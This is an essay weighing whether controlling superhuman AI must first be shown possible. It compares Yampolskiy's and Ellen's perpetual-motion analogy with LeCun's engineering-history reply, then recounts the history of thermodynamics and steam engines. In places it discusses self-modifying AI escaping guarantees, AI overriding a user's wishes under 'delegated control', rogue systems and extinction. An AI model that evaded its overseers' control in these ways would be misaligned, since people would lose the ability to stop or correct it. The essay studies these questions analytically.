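# Must theory come before engineering in controlling superhuman AI? The argument from perpetual motion, steam, bridges and flight

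## The demand for proof before building, and the reply from engineering history

Several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, meaning systems that would outdo people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers call this "superintelligence" and use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) more loosely for a machine with roughly human breadth. Some researchers hold that nobody should build a superhuman AI until somebody has shown, at least in principle, that people could control it. They often compare controlling an ever more capable machine for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, and suggest that no amount of effort may be enough to do it. A perpetual motion machine would deliver work for ever, either with no energy supply (the first kind) or by drawing heat from a single reservoir and turning all of it into work (the second kind), and both kinds would break the laws of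 thermodynamics. Other researchers answer from the history of engineering. They argue that people ground lenses, ran steam engines and flew aeroplanes before anyone could properly explain them, and that AI need be no different.

Control here means people's continuing ability to keep a system's behaviour within limits they set, including the ability to stop or correct it. Indefinite control lasts without end, through every later and more capable version of the system. Most of the dispute is over indefinite control, though people on both sides tend to call it just "control".

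Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has pressed the demand for proof since at least 2020. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four possible meanings of "control", using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, the software infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at the gym because the software judges that a workout would be good for them. Delegated control is not control in the sense just defined, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, because the AI is in charge. He makes a similar point about babies, who are not in control even though far more capable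 adults look after them.

His statement of the problem is more demanding than the definition above. He asks how humanity can remain *safely* in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. People give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so he counts an obedient machine as unsafe too. Even a machine that people could always stop might fail his test, which affects how to read his conclusion that the problem has no solution.

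The demand for proof draws on computer science, where some problems are provably unsolvable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish running. Yampolskiy considered it standard practice to check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. That is probably too strong, since researchers spent decades looking for fast ways to factor large numbers without first proving that any exist. Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could solve the control problem in principle. He wrote that the burden of proof lies with whoever says they can, and that they would ideally meet it with a constructive proof, which presents the control method instead of only showing that one exists.

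He found little rigour on either side when he surveyed the field. Tobias Baumann, for instance, put the chance of success at a narrow form of alignment (getting an AI's goals to match its operators' goals) at about 90 per cent, or about 80 per cent after allowing for what other thoughtful people believed, but both numbers were judgements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had warned in 2008 against being too quick to take the opposite view and call something impossible. He pointed out that such a claim covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. His examples were the claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, get useful energy from nuclear reactions or fly to the Moon.

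Yampolskiy also deliberately chose the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He reasoned that if people could control that, they could control anything easier. Failure in this case would not rule out controlling easier systems, and he does not claim that it would. He calls a program that only plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable and leaves the cases in between for future work.

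### The comparison with perpetual motion

By 2024 Yampolskiy was making the point by analogy with perpetual motion. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of AI control, opens the essay *Designing for perpetual control* (2025) with one of Yampolskiy's remarks. Yampolskiy says that an advanced AI keeps learning and rewriting its own code, unlike static software. He says everyone accepts that physics rules out a perpetual motion device, yet AI researchers promise a "perpetual safety device" that will keep each new version as safe as the last.

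Yampolskiy used nearly the same phrase when Nate Hagens interviewed him on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification. He said a "perpetual safety machine" could never fail, despite any amount of self-improvement, any number of hostile users and any successful hack, and he doubted that complex software can have that property. When Hagens asked about his estimate of a 99 per cent chance of human extinction, Yampolskiy answered that he was using the number to express an impossibility, much as anyone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion device would say zero. The figure is therefore not a forecast that he worked out from data. He proposed a permanent ban on general superintelligence that would still allow narrow systems such as protein-folding models. This was stricter than his position in 2020, when he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans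 and called for more money for safety research.

Ellen had drawn the comparison earlier, in *The Control Problem*, with a list of things that clever people tried to achieve but that proved impossible. The list starts with perpetual motion machines, followed by a theory uniting general relativity and quantum mechanics using local variables; a distributed database that is always consistent, always available and tolerant of breaks in the network; and a formal system for mathematics that is consistent, complete and decidable.

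The physics entry mixes a proven impossibility with an unsolved question. Physicists have ruled out local hidden-variable accounts of quantum mechanics, given some mild assumptions, but they have not yet united quantum mechanics with general relativity. The database and the formal system are sounder examples, but each is impossible only if it must have all the desired properties at once. Engineers routinely build databases for owners who accept slightly stale data while the network is broken. Perhaps people could likewise have much of what they want from a controlled superhuman AI without having all of it. Yampolskiy rejects that compromise, writing that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is a possible outcome.

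Ellen does not claim that his list settles the matter. He grants that flying machines and steering a rocket to the Moon once seemed impossible, and that control may turn out to be merely very hard. He wants researchers to define "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", write down the rules that any such physical system must obey, and see whether a contradiction follows. *The Control Problem* omits the formal reasoning for brevity, but it describes control as a loop in which the system detects what is happening around it, models it, simulates the effects of acting, compares those effects with reference values and corrects its course. No such loop can catch everything. Ellen asks whether more control is possible than is necessary, which usefully replaces a yes-or-no question with a comparison of two amounts. He believes the possible amount falls short, but he quantifies neither.

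He wants the answer before anyone builds the system because the obvious experiment, building it and watching whether people die, cannot be repeated. He asks how testing one possibly safe design after another differs from what medieval inventors did with perpetual motion. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists. As a hedge, Ellen proposed spending a few million on the possibility that none does.

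Ellen develops the analogy further in the 2025 essay. A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings, and no arrangement of parts can feed all of that energy back. Ellen argues that a learning machine, which keeps modifying itself in response to what it takes in, would keep running but lose its potential to run as intended. Its modifications accumulate, perhaps only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe, and engineers' corrections cannot keep it on those paths. His "perpetual learning machine" is an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient heat engine that physicists use in calculations. In practice, he has hundreds of years in mind.

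The physics half of this analogy has much stronger support than the AI half. Physicists can measure energy, and a conservation law governs it. Ellen offers no comparable measure of intended function, and in *Designing for perpetual control* he supports his claim that corrections must fail with only a brief appeal to "complex evolutionary dynamics". One reader replied there that humanity also seems to be a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic would apply to people.

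A commenter raised another objection in a forum discussion of the earlier essay, under the heading *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, arguing that an AI with the right goals would notice the danger of drift and design a successor robust enough to resist it. Ellen answered that error correction cannot do this at every level of a working system and told the commenter that "the burden of proof is on you". The commenter had already given up on containing such a system, so the proposal relies on the AI to keep itself safe, and people would not be controlling it in the sense defined above.

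### Impossible, unproven, or not yet allowed

Much of this debate conflates three claims that need different support: that control is impossible, that control is unproven, and that building must wait for a proof. Showing that control is impossible requires an argument that covers every possible design. The claim that control is unproven concerns the current state of knowledge, and anyone can check it by looking for a proof. The claim that building must wait is a rule about what to do, and it needs a premise about what happens if the builders go ahead and turn out to be wrong.

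The claim that control is impossible, like perpetual motion, fits with the demand for proof before building less well than it seems to. If control is impossible, no one will ever prove it possible, and a rule that builders must wait for proof amounts to a permanent ban. If control is only unproven, waiting may make sense, and so does looking for the proof. Someone who thinks control will probably work could still accept the rule because a mistake might be final, without relying on the comparison with perpetual motion.

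All three claims appear in Yampolskiy's paper. Early on he writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. In the discussion he places the burden of proof on the optimists. In the conclusion he says that no possible design for a superintelligence is safe. His 2026 call for a permanent ban follows from that last position. Ellen leans the same way, but his practical request in *The Control Problem* is for somebody to find out whether that position is correct.

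### The argument premise by premise

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, one premise at a time. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. From Yampolskiy's appearance, the models extracted eight premises leading to the conclusion that the problem of controlling a superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. The table below condenses the wording, and its last column marks the premises that come from the comparison with perpetual motion.

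| Premise | Kind | From the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. | Fact | Yes |
| Controlling a superintelligence permanently is analogous to building a perpetual safety machine. | Definition | Yes |
| AI systems will keep improving and learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet hostile users. | Forecast | No |
| An existential failure leaves no second chance, unlike a failure of cybersecurity. | Fact | No |
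| Guaranteeing permanent safety means writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. | Cause and effect | No |
| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. | Fact (unstated, inferred by the models) | No |
| Formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, can approach certainty but never reach it. | Fact | No |
| A self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, so no guarantee about it can last. | Cause and effect | No |

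Only two of the eight premises come from the comparison with perpetual motion. One is that perpetual motion is impossible, which nobody disputes. The other is that permanent control resembles perpetual motion, which is the point in dispute, and Koçak and colleagues class it as a definition. Any evidence for the resemblance has to come from the remaining six premises, which can be stated unchanged without any knowledge of perpetual motion.

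Those six premises support different claims. The premise about bugs sets a stricter standard than safety requires, since most bugs in working software harm nobody. Safety requires people to keep a system free of catastrophic failures, and the record of ordinary bugs is weak evidence about whether they can. The limits of formal verification show that nobody can *guarantee* control, which is a weaker claim than that control will fail. The premise about storing code elsewhere is the most specific to AI and comes closest to explaining how control would fail.

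The premise about second chances is the main support for the rule about waiting. It adds nothing to the case for impossibility, since a task does not become impossible in principle just because failure would be final.

The comparison with perpetual motion settles little by itself, since others use it for a different purpose. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, applies it to superintelligence itself. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, Lawrence (2025) imagines the carmakers of 1925 all investing in a car that needs no fuel, and suspects that today's spending on superintelligence is the modern equivalent. He hopes to support this with physics, starting from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules and so seems to get round the second law of thermodynamics. Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing information must give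 off heat, is one way to rescue the law, and Lawrence takes it as a hint that thermodynamics may limit intelligence too. He admits that the work is far from finished, and he has not yet derived a limit. In a footnote he narrows the target to a superintelligence "singularity", so his argument might not apply to a machine only somewhat more capable than people.

Lawrence and Yampolskiy each use perpetual motion as an analogy for something he already believed impossible, which for Lawrence is superintelligence itself and for Yampolskiy is controlling it. If Lawrence is right, there will be no superintelligence to control, and Yampolskiy's ban would forbid something nobody could build. Yampolskiy, however, told Hagens that the leading laboratories would probably reach superintelligence in 2027.

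### The reply from engineering history

The best-known reply from history was first made to a different complaint, that researchers in machine learning were relying on methods they did not understand. Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, made that complaint in 2017 in a talk accepting an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and compared current practice to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that in the history of technology the artefact has "almost always" come before the theory. His examples were the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He attributed this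 pattern to theorists, who he said study simple phenomena when left to themselves and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because training was not guaranteed to converge on a good solution, and had favoured methods with better theorems and worse results. He wrote that blaming the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, the physicists who later helped to explain heat and work.

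The list's historical accuracy depends on which theory is paired with which machine. Radio came before information theory, but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted the waves that radio uses. Turing's mathematical account of what any computing machine can do dates from 1936, before the first electronic computers ran. LeCun was also defending the use of methods that demonstrably worked, not writing about control, and in his setting a failed method wastes some of a researcher's time and computing power.

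He has since extended the same reasoning to safety, in his own conversation with Fridman, which Koçak and colleagues also reconstructed. He expects superhuman AI to arrive gradually, with builders first making systems about as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as the systems get smarter. Engineers built turbojets without first inventing a general principle of safety, then refined the designs over decades, and better turbojets were also safer. He added that many groups will be building AI at once, so people could use well-behaved systems against any that went rogue. He places his hopes in "objective-driven" systems, which would have rules such as obeying humans built in. He says the large language models behind today's chatbots cannot be controlled in this way.

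In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun said he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He therefore does not avoid the problem of controlling such machines by denying that they will come.

Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy and traced their disagreement to three points, none of them a clash of values, since both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. The first is a forecast of whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. The other two concern recoverable failure, meaning a failure after which people can still find the cause, repair the design and try again. LeCun thinks that good AI systems could make even a catastrophic failure recoverable, and Yampolskiy does not. LeCun also points out that countermeasures have followed every earlier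 breakthrough, and Yampolskiy doubts that this record applies to a failure that nobody survives. Koçak and colleagues don't judge which arguments are sound, but their comparison suggests that the turbojet example is weakest as a guide to such a failure, because engineers were still there to take a failed engine apart.

### Four things that people call theory

Some of the disagreement is about the word "theory", which covers at least four things here.

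A *possibility proof* is an argument from stated assumptions that something can be done, whether or not anyone yet knows how. For example, someone who knows that a jigsaw's pieces all came from one printed sheet, and that none are missing, knows that they fit together even without knowing where any piece goes.

An *impossibility result* is an argument from stated assumptions that no design can do a certain thing. For example, nobody can pay exactly seven pence with only two-pence coins, because any number of them adds up to an even sum, so there is no need to try each combination. The conclusion depends on the assumptions, though, and no longer holds if the shopkeeper can give change.

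*Design theory* lets engineers calculate whether a particular design will work before they build it. A carpenter with a table of how far planks sag under load can tell whether a shelf will hold the books before cutting any wood.

*Explanatory theory* is an account of why an existing method works. Bakers raised bread for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur and other nineteenth-century scientists explained what yeast does in dough.

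LeCun's examples are mostly about explanatory theory, and perhaps some design theory. Nobody in Watt's day needed a possibility proof for the steam engine, because anyone could go and see one running. Yampolskiy asks for a possibility proof and believes he has an impossibility result. Ellen asks for whichever of the two is available. LeCun's claim that engineers seldom wait for an explanation and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has shown indefinite control to be possible could therefore both be true, and neither answers the other. Yampolskiy complicates this a little by preferring a constructive proof, which takes him some way towards design theory. A bare possibility proof would show that some controllable design exists, but might not tell engineers which one.

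## How perpetual motion was ruled out

Yampolskiy and Ellen use perpetual motion as their model of an impossible project, so it matters how people came to reject it. Inventors failed for centuries, and a few worked out why their own machines failed, but no single proof settled the question. By 1586, at least one engineer was confident enough to use the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise in other proofs. Physicists reached the laws that now explain it more than 250 years later.

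### Leonardo's wheels and Stevin's chain

Leonardo da Vinci at first hoped that perpetual motion was possible. Between about 1487 and 1490 he drew a perpetual wheel and a water machine meant to drive itself, and according to Museo Galileo's *Studies on perpetual wheels* he probably built models too. Wheels of this sort usually carried weights on hinged arms or in curved channels, so that the weights on one side always hung farther from the axle. The idea was that this side would keep sinking and so keep the wheel turning.

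Leonardo eventually decided that a perpetual wheel would not work. In a notebook quoted in Museo Galileo's *Reflection on the impossibility of perpetual motion*, he reasoned that the centre of whatever weight the wheel carries will come to rest below the axle, however ingenious the design. Museo Galileo's *Studies for the design of a perpetual wheel with articulated arms* describes how, in another notebook, from 1493–95, he worked out the turning effect of each arm of one such wheel and argued from his own mechanical propositions that it could not work. In *Against Speculators*, he told other seekers of perpetual motion to "go and be the companions of the searchers for gold", meaning the alchemists.

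So even this early rejection was based on more than repeated failures. But the objection only covers wheels meant to be driven by weights, so an inventor who accepted it could still try magnets or heat.

Simon Stevin, an engineer from Bruges, worked in the opposite direction. He took it for granted that a certain perpetual motion machine would fail, and deduced something useful from that. He wanted to know how hard a ball pulls down a slope. He imagined a triangular block standing on its base, with one sloping side twice as long as the other, and a closed loop of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls draped over it. Four balls lie on the long slope, two lie on the short slope, and eight hang underneath. The proof by Stevin, in *The Principal Works of Simon Stevin, Mechanics*, then runs roughly as follows:

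1. Suppose the four balls on the long slope pull harder than the two on the short slope. The eight balls below hang symmetrically, four to each side, so they make no difference, and the loop starts to slide.
2. After the loop has slid round a few places, there is a ball everywhere that there was a ball before. The arrangement is the same, so whatever made the loop slide is still at work, and it slides for ever.
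3. That would be perpetual motion, which Stevin calls absurd. The same reasoning applies if the two balls pull harder than the four, so the loop must stay where it is.
4. Take away the eight hanging balls, four from each side. The four and the two that remain must still balance.

Each ball on the short, steep side therefore pulls twice as hard as each ball on the long side. More generally, the law of the inclined plane states that on slopes of equal height, the pull is inversely proportional to the length of the slope. If the short side is vertical, a ball on the long slope balances a ball of half its weight hanging freely. In *Inclined plane*, Stevin applied the law to level ground and concluded that moving a ship or a wagon takes not even "the force of a fly" beyond what is needed to overcome friction and other obstacles.

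The editor of the *Principal Works* objects in a footnote that perpetual motion is not absurd in an ideal world without friction, which is the world of Stevin's proof. A frictionless loop would circulate for ever if somebody pushed it. But Stevin's loop would have to start by itself and keep gaining speed, so it could go on driving a mill with no supply of energy, which is impossible. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell thought Stevin's premise perfectly sound. He argued that weight can only pull a chain towards some resting position and that, once there, the chain has no tendency to go further.

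### The refusal of 1775

By the eighteenth century, most people who knew mechanics had stopped expecting a perpetual motion machine, though they said so with varying confidence. *Perpetual Movement*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, noted that all attempts had failed but said only that there was "reason to think, from the principles of mechanics," that success was impossible.

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, that is, constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle, and on a few similar subjects. These papers took up a great deal of time and produced nothing. Amateurs sent them in the hope of the Academy's approval, and Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, counts more than 300 on the circle from 1686 onwards. The one that exhausted the Academy's patience came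 from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who made π equal to 256/81 by using his own rule that the square root of a quantity is an eighth of it. The minute mentions only the circle, but Jacob reports that the ban also covered trisecting an angle and perpetual motion.

Jacob lists the four reasons the Academy published for refusing the circle-squarers. First, James Gregory and Isaac Newton had given arguments that pointed towards impossibility. Second, seventy years of experience had shown that refuting circle-squarers did not change their minds. Third, there was a popular rumour that governments would pay a large reward for the solution. Fourth, some families had suffered badly from a relative's obsession.

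The Academy acted on the claim that squaring the circle is impossible before anyone had proved it. Ferdinand Lindemann completed a proof more than a century later, in 1882. As early as 1701, the Academy's own memoirs had remarked that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they had been willing to speak without an absolute demonstration. A mistake by the Academy would have done little harm, because an inventor refused a hearing in Paris could still build the machine at home. Yampolskiy's proposed ban would stop people from building, so a mistaken refusal would do more harm. He would reply that a mistaken permission would do even more.

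### Carnot's argument

In 1824, when steam engines had been in use for more than a century, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked what is the most work a given quantity of heat can yield, and whether some fluid other than steam would yield more. To answer, he assumed that perpetual motion is impossible, much as Stevin had. Norton (2022) reconstructs the argument in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*.

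Carnot believed that heat was caloric, a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. On this view, an engine gets work by letting caloric fall from a hot place to a cold one, much as a mill gets work from falling water, and all the caloric reaches the cold place. He imagined a reversible engine, in which heat passes only between things at almost exactly the same temperature. A slight change can make this engine run backwards, using work to move caloric from cold to hot.

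Suppose a reversible engine produces 21 units of work each time it lets 100 units of caloric fall from a hot body to a cold one. (The numbers are illustrative and are not Carnot's.) Suppose also that a better engine gets 30 units of work from the same 100 units of caloric between the same two temperatures. The better engine can use 21 of its 30 units to run the reversible engine backwards, which lifts all 100 units of caloric back to the hot body. Everything is then as it was at the start, except that 9 units of work are left over, and the pair can repeat this indefinitely. Carnot called this "an unlimited creation of motive power" and declared it inadmissible, so no engine can do better than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

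It follows that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, since otherwise a better one could run a worse one in reverse and produce perpetual motion. The maximum efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, so it is the same for steam, alcohol vapour and mercury vapour. As Norton points out, Carnot reached this result without a law of energy conservation or a second law of thermodynamics. He needed only the premise that perpetual motion is impossible.

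Nobody can build a truly reversible engine, because it would have to run without a temperature difference, and heat needs one to flow. Norton describes the idea as self-contradictory if taken literally, but real engines can approach it as a limit by running ever more gently. He traces the idea to Carnot's father Lazare, who argued in 1783 that a machine of any design transmits motion most efficiently when nothing in it collides and every change is gradual.

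Carnot was wrong about heat. Caloric does not exist, and an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. Norton calls this mistake fortuitous. Someone who starts from the idea that engines turn heat into work will naturally suppose that the best engine converts all of it and needs no cold side. Carnot thought that caloric had to go somewhere, so he rightly put the cold side at the centre of his theory. A false explanatory theory led him to a correct limit. This counts a little against the view that researchers must understand what intelligence is before they can prove anything about controlling it, although one lucky case is weak evidence.

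### Energy and the second law

The caloric theory lost support in the 1840s. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, argued in 1842 that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, which he estimated. James Joule, a Manchester brewer, measured the rate in a series of experiments. In the best known, he used falling weights to turn paddles in water and recorded how much the water warmed. In modern figures, a kilogram falling about 427 metres does enough work to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. Hermann von Helmholtz generalised the result in 1847. He assumed that nobody can get work endlessly from nothing, and derived from this what people now call the conservation of energy, or the first law of thermodynamics.

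This ruled out perpetual motion machines with no energy supply, but it also undermined Carnot's argument. With heat and work both counted in joules, the reversible engine takes in 100 joules of heat, does 21 joules of work and gives off the other 79 on the cold side. The supposedly better engine takes in 100, does 30 joules of work and gives off 70. When the reversible engine is run backwards as before, it uses 21 joules of work to draw 79 joules from the cold side and return 100 to the hot side. The pair still delivers 9 joules of work, but that energy now comes from the cold side, which loses 79 joules and gets back only 70. No energy has been created, so the first law does not rule out the pair.

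Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, in 1851 repaired the argument by adding a second premise. Clausius assumed that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else also changes. Thomson assumed, in effect, that nobody can run an engine merely by cooling the coldest thing around. Each assumption implies the other, and both are versions of the second law of thermodynamics. The second law rules out a ship powered only by heat from the seawater, which conservation of energy alone would allow.

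The second law turns Carnot's ceiling into a formula. An engine's work is the heat it takes in minus the heat it gives off. Thomson went on to define an absolute temperature scale on which, for a reversible engine, the heat given off divided by the heat taken in equals the cold temperature divided by the hot one. Dividing the work by the heat taken in then gives

efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Tc and Th are the cold and hot temperatures in kelvin. For an engine working between boiling water at 373 K and a room at 293 K, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent. At least 79 of every 100 joules must go to waste however clever the designer is. Raising the hot side to 800 K lifts the ceiling to about 63 per cent.

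By this point, the case against perpetual motion was stronger than it had been in Leonardo's day, because it no longer relied only on failed wheels, each of which showed only that one particular wheel didn't work. Stevin, Carnot and Helmholtz had each assumed that perpetual motion was impossible and derived results that other people could check on slopes, engines and thermometers, and the results held up. That record of correct consequences, more than the number of failed machines, is why a patent examiner today can reject a perpetual motion machine without reading the drawings. The claim that AI control is impossible has no such record so far.

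Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines and also sets a maximum efficiency for any other heat engine, so engineers know where to look for improvement. A comparable result about AI would set an upper limit on what people can control under stated conditions.

Thermodynamics does not cover safety. A boiler about to burst obeys both laws. The formula includes two temperatures, but not the strength of the iron or the state of the valve. If anything, it gives designers a reason to run hotter, which with steam usually means higher pressure. A proof that established only what is possible for superhuman AI would also leave out safety.

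### Whether one definition ended the search

*AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion*, a 2026 essay, gives a much tidier history. In its account, brilliant people chased perpetual motion for about 700 years, until Kelvin ended the pursuit in 1850 by defining energy as what a system transfers out when it does work. By that definition, a machine that worked for ever would need infinite energy, which makes it as incoherent as a square circle. The essay concludes that people working on AI alignment are making real technical gains without getting any nearer to their goal, like the engineers who made ever better flywheels.

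The dates do not fit the argument, because perpetual motion was rejected long before 1850 and people still pursued it afterwards. Stevin called it absurd in 1586, and Carnot wrote in 1824 that it went against accepted ideas. *Perpetual Motion*, an old reference article, held that from about the middle of the seventeenth century everyone who had mastered mechanics could see it was impossible. A Scientific American article from December 1852, also titled *Perpetual Motion*, reports that an American consul had written to the French Academy about the subject for a fellow citizen. It adds that many Americans still believed there was a great prize for the discovery, though the Academy had tried to end a similar rumour in 1775.

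The larger problem is that a definition cannot show that perpetual motion is impossible. Somebody could accept Kelvin's definition word for word and still hope for a machine that makes fresh energy as it runs. The reason to give up that hope is that energy is conserved, which people learned from experiments like Joule's. The definition does not rule out the ship that runs on seawater either. The essay also wrongly claims that a flywheel would need an infinitely strong push to spin for ever. Without friction an ordinary push would be enough, since a freely spinning wheel does no work.

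Still, the essay is right that failure alone never proves a goal is impossible. It is also right that steady improvement does not prove the goal is getting closer, since better bearings brought nobody nearer to perpetual motion.

The essay's argument about AI assumes that alignment would require a set of chips that people can trust to function like a moral person. It holds that no set of numbers can do this, because good people are good as a result of having lived human lives. Whether or not this is right about morality, it does not settle the question of control, since a lift stays within the limits people set for it without being a moral person. A footnote lists more technical obstacles, such as finding a reward function (the score that training pushes a system to maximise) that matches human preferences in unfamiliar situations. The footnote calls the first two requirements only "probably-impossible",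 which is much weaker than the "literally impossible" of the main text.

### What would have to be conserved

The total amount of energy stays the same however an inventor arranges a machine's parts, and this one fact rules out every machine meant to keep doing work without an energy supply. If controlling superhuman AI is impossible in the same way, something should play the role that energy plays in this argument.

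Ellen's *Designing for perpetual control* describes engineers who build parts that work as intended and hope that this functioning will be conserved over time. It also mentions a "control inequality" that may be impossible to satisfy. If somebody derived it from premises that no experiment has ever contradicted, and other researchers verified the reasoning, he thinks that should be enough to shift resources from control research to stopping AGI development. That seems fair, but the essay does not state the inequality, so nobody can verify it yet.

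Functioning is also hard to treat as a conserved quantity, because it depends on what somebody wants. The same change to a program can ruin it for one user and improve it for another, though both would agree on how many joules the computer used. People also create functioning all the time without violating any physical law, as when a mechanic mends a worn brake.

Perhaps the second law is the closer parallel, since Ellen's point is that things go wrong unless something keeps putting them right. But under the second law, people can still restore order in one place by supplying energy from outside, as they do with a refrigerator. A machine can't run forever without a suitable energy supply, but a clock can run for centuries if somebody keeps winding it. The analogy would therefore at most rule out an AI that stays safe with no outside correction, and people who hope to control AI generally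 expect to keep testing it, repairing it and restoring it from clean copies.

Ellen answers that the corrections cannot keep up. He may be right, but showing this would require estimating both how fast errors accumulate and how fast they can be corrected, just as predicting whether a leaking boat will sink requires estimating the leak and the capacity of the pump. Physicists have faced the same question about errors in quantum computing. Ellen's suggestion that only a tiny fraction of the possible modifications are safe does not provide these estimates. Nearly every way of rearranging the parts of a watch would ruin it, yet watches keep time because their parts do not move around at random. He half concedes this in a footnote, where he asks, without answering, whether some especially stable pieces of code, such as those that hold the reference values for control, could keep the rest of the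 system off a dangerous path.

He is impatient with readers who say that nobody can be 100 per cent certain of anything, even a law of physics, and he argues that humanity should not stake its survival on a fundamental law turning out to be false. He is surely right about thermodynamics. The same reasoning would apply to AI control if the argument that control is impossible were as well established as the laws of thermodynamics, but so far it is not.

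An argument against AI control might not need a conserved quantity. Stevin had none, and Carnot relied on caloric, which does not exist. Both arguments rested on a well-supported premise that the machine in question would contradict. For perpetual motion, the support came at first from many failed attempts, most of them harmless. There is no comparable record of failed attempts to control superhuman AI, and if Yampolskiy is right about the stakes, building one up would be too dangerous. The premise would more likely have to come from mathematics, as in Turing's proof of 1936, which required no measurements. The argument would then depend on a theorem about programs and would no longer need the comparison with perpetual motion.

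## Steam engines, boilers and governors before their theories

The steam engine is the strongest example on LeCun's list. When Carnot published in 1824, people had been pumping water out of mines with steam for more than a century, and the laws of thermodynamics came later still. But a steam plant contains at least three devices. The engine turns heat into work, the boiler makes and holds the steam, and the governor keeps the engine's speed steady. Engineers built all three before anyone had an adequate theory of them. The lack of theory mostly wasted coal in the case of the engine, but it led to deaths in the case of the boiler.

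### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump with no piston in 1698. Steam filled a metal vessel, cold water poured over the outside condensed it, and the partial vacuum drew water up from below. Fresh steam then pushed that water further up a pipe. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 had a piston in an upright cylinder, and a jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed the steam. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam pulled the pump rods up.

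Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam. Each jet of water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, added a second vessel that stayed cold and condensed the steam there, so the cylinder could stay hot. He patented this separate condenser in 1769, and according to a University of Houston account, it doubled the efficiency of steam engines.

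Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel of coal. A bushel of good coal weighed 84 pounds and gives off roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat when burned, so dividing the duty by 900 million gives the efficiency. In the table below, the figures for Savery and Newcomen are rough modern estimates. The rest come from duties that the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick reported in letters of December 1828, printed in *Life of Richard Trevithick*.

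| Engine | Date | Duty (millions) | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's pump | 1698 | – | Well under 1% |
| Newcomen's engine | 1712 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Large Watt engine, by Watt's own figures | Patent 1769 | 18 | 2% |
| Binner Downs mine, before and after heating the cylinder | By 1828 | 41, then 63 | 5%, then 7% |
| Wheal Towan mine | By 1828 | 87 | 10% |

Duty rose about seventeenfold between Newcomen's engines and the one at Wheal Towan, and thermodynamics contributed almost nothing. Trevithick, who had pioneered high-pressure steam, wrote in 1828 that nobody had satisfactorily explained why high-pressure engines did so much better than low-pressure ones, and that "all theory yet laid down must be defective". By Watt's figures, the larger engine at Binner Downs should have burned 11.25 bushels of coal an hour, but it burned 3. Carnot had already given the main reason, that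 high-pressure steam is hotter and so allows a greater fall in temperature, but few engineers read his book in the years after it appeared.

Trevithick and his colleagues learned much by experiment instead. At Binner Downs they surrounded the cylinder with brick flues and lit small fires in them, and the engine's daily coal consumption fell from 108 bushels to 72, including the 5 burned in the flues. When the flue fires went out, consumption rose again. Trevithick found this so hard to believe that he repeated the test himself, and measured 12 bushels in four hours with the flues lit and 17 without. The heat was stopping steam from condensing on the cylinder walls. At Wheal Towan, the engineers got a better result more simply, by packing sawdust round the boiler, cylinder and pipes.

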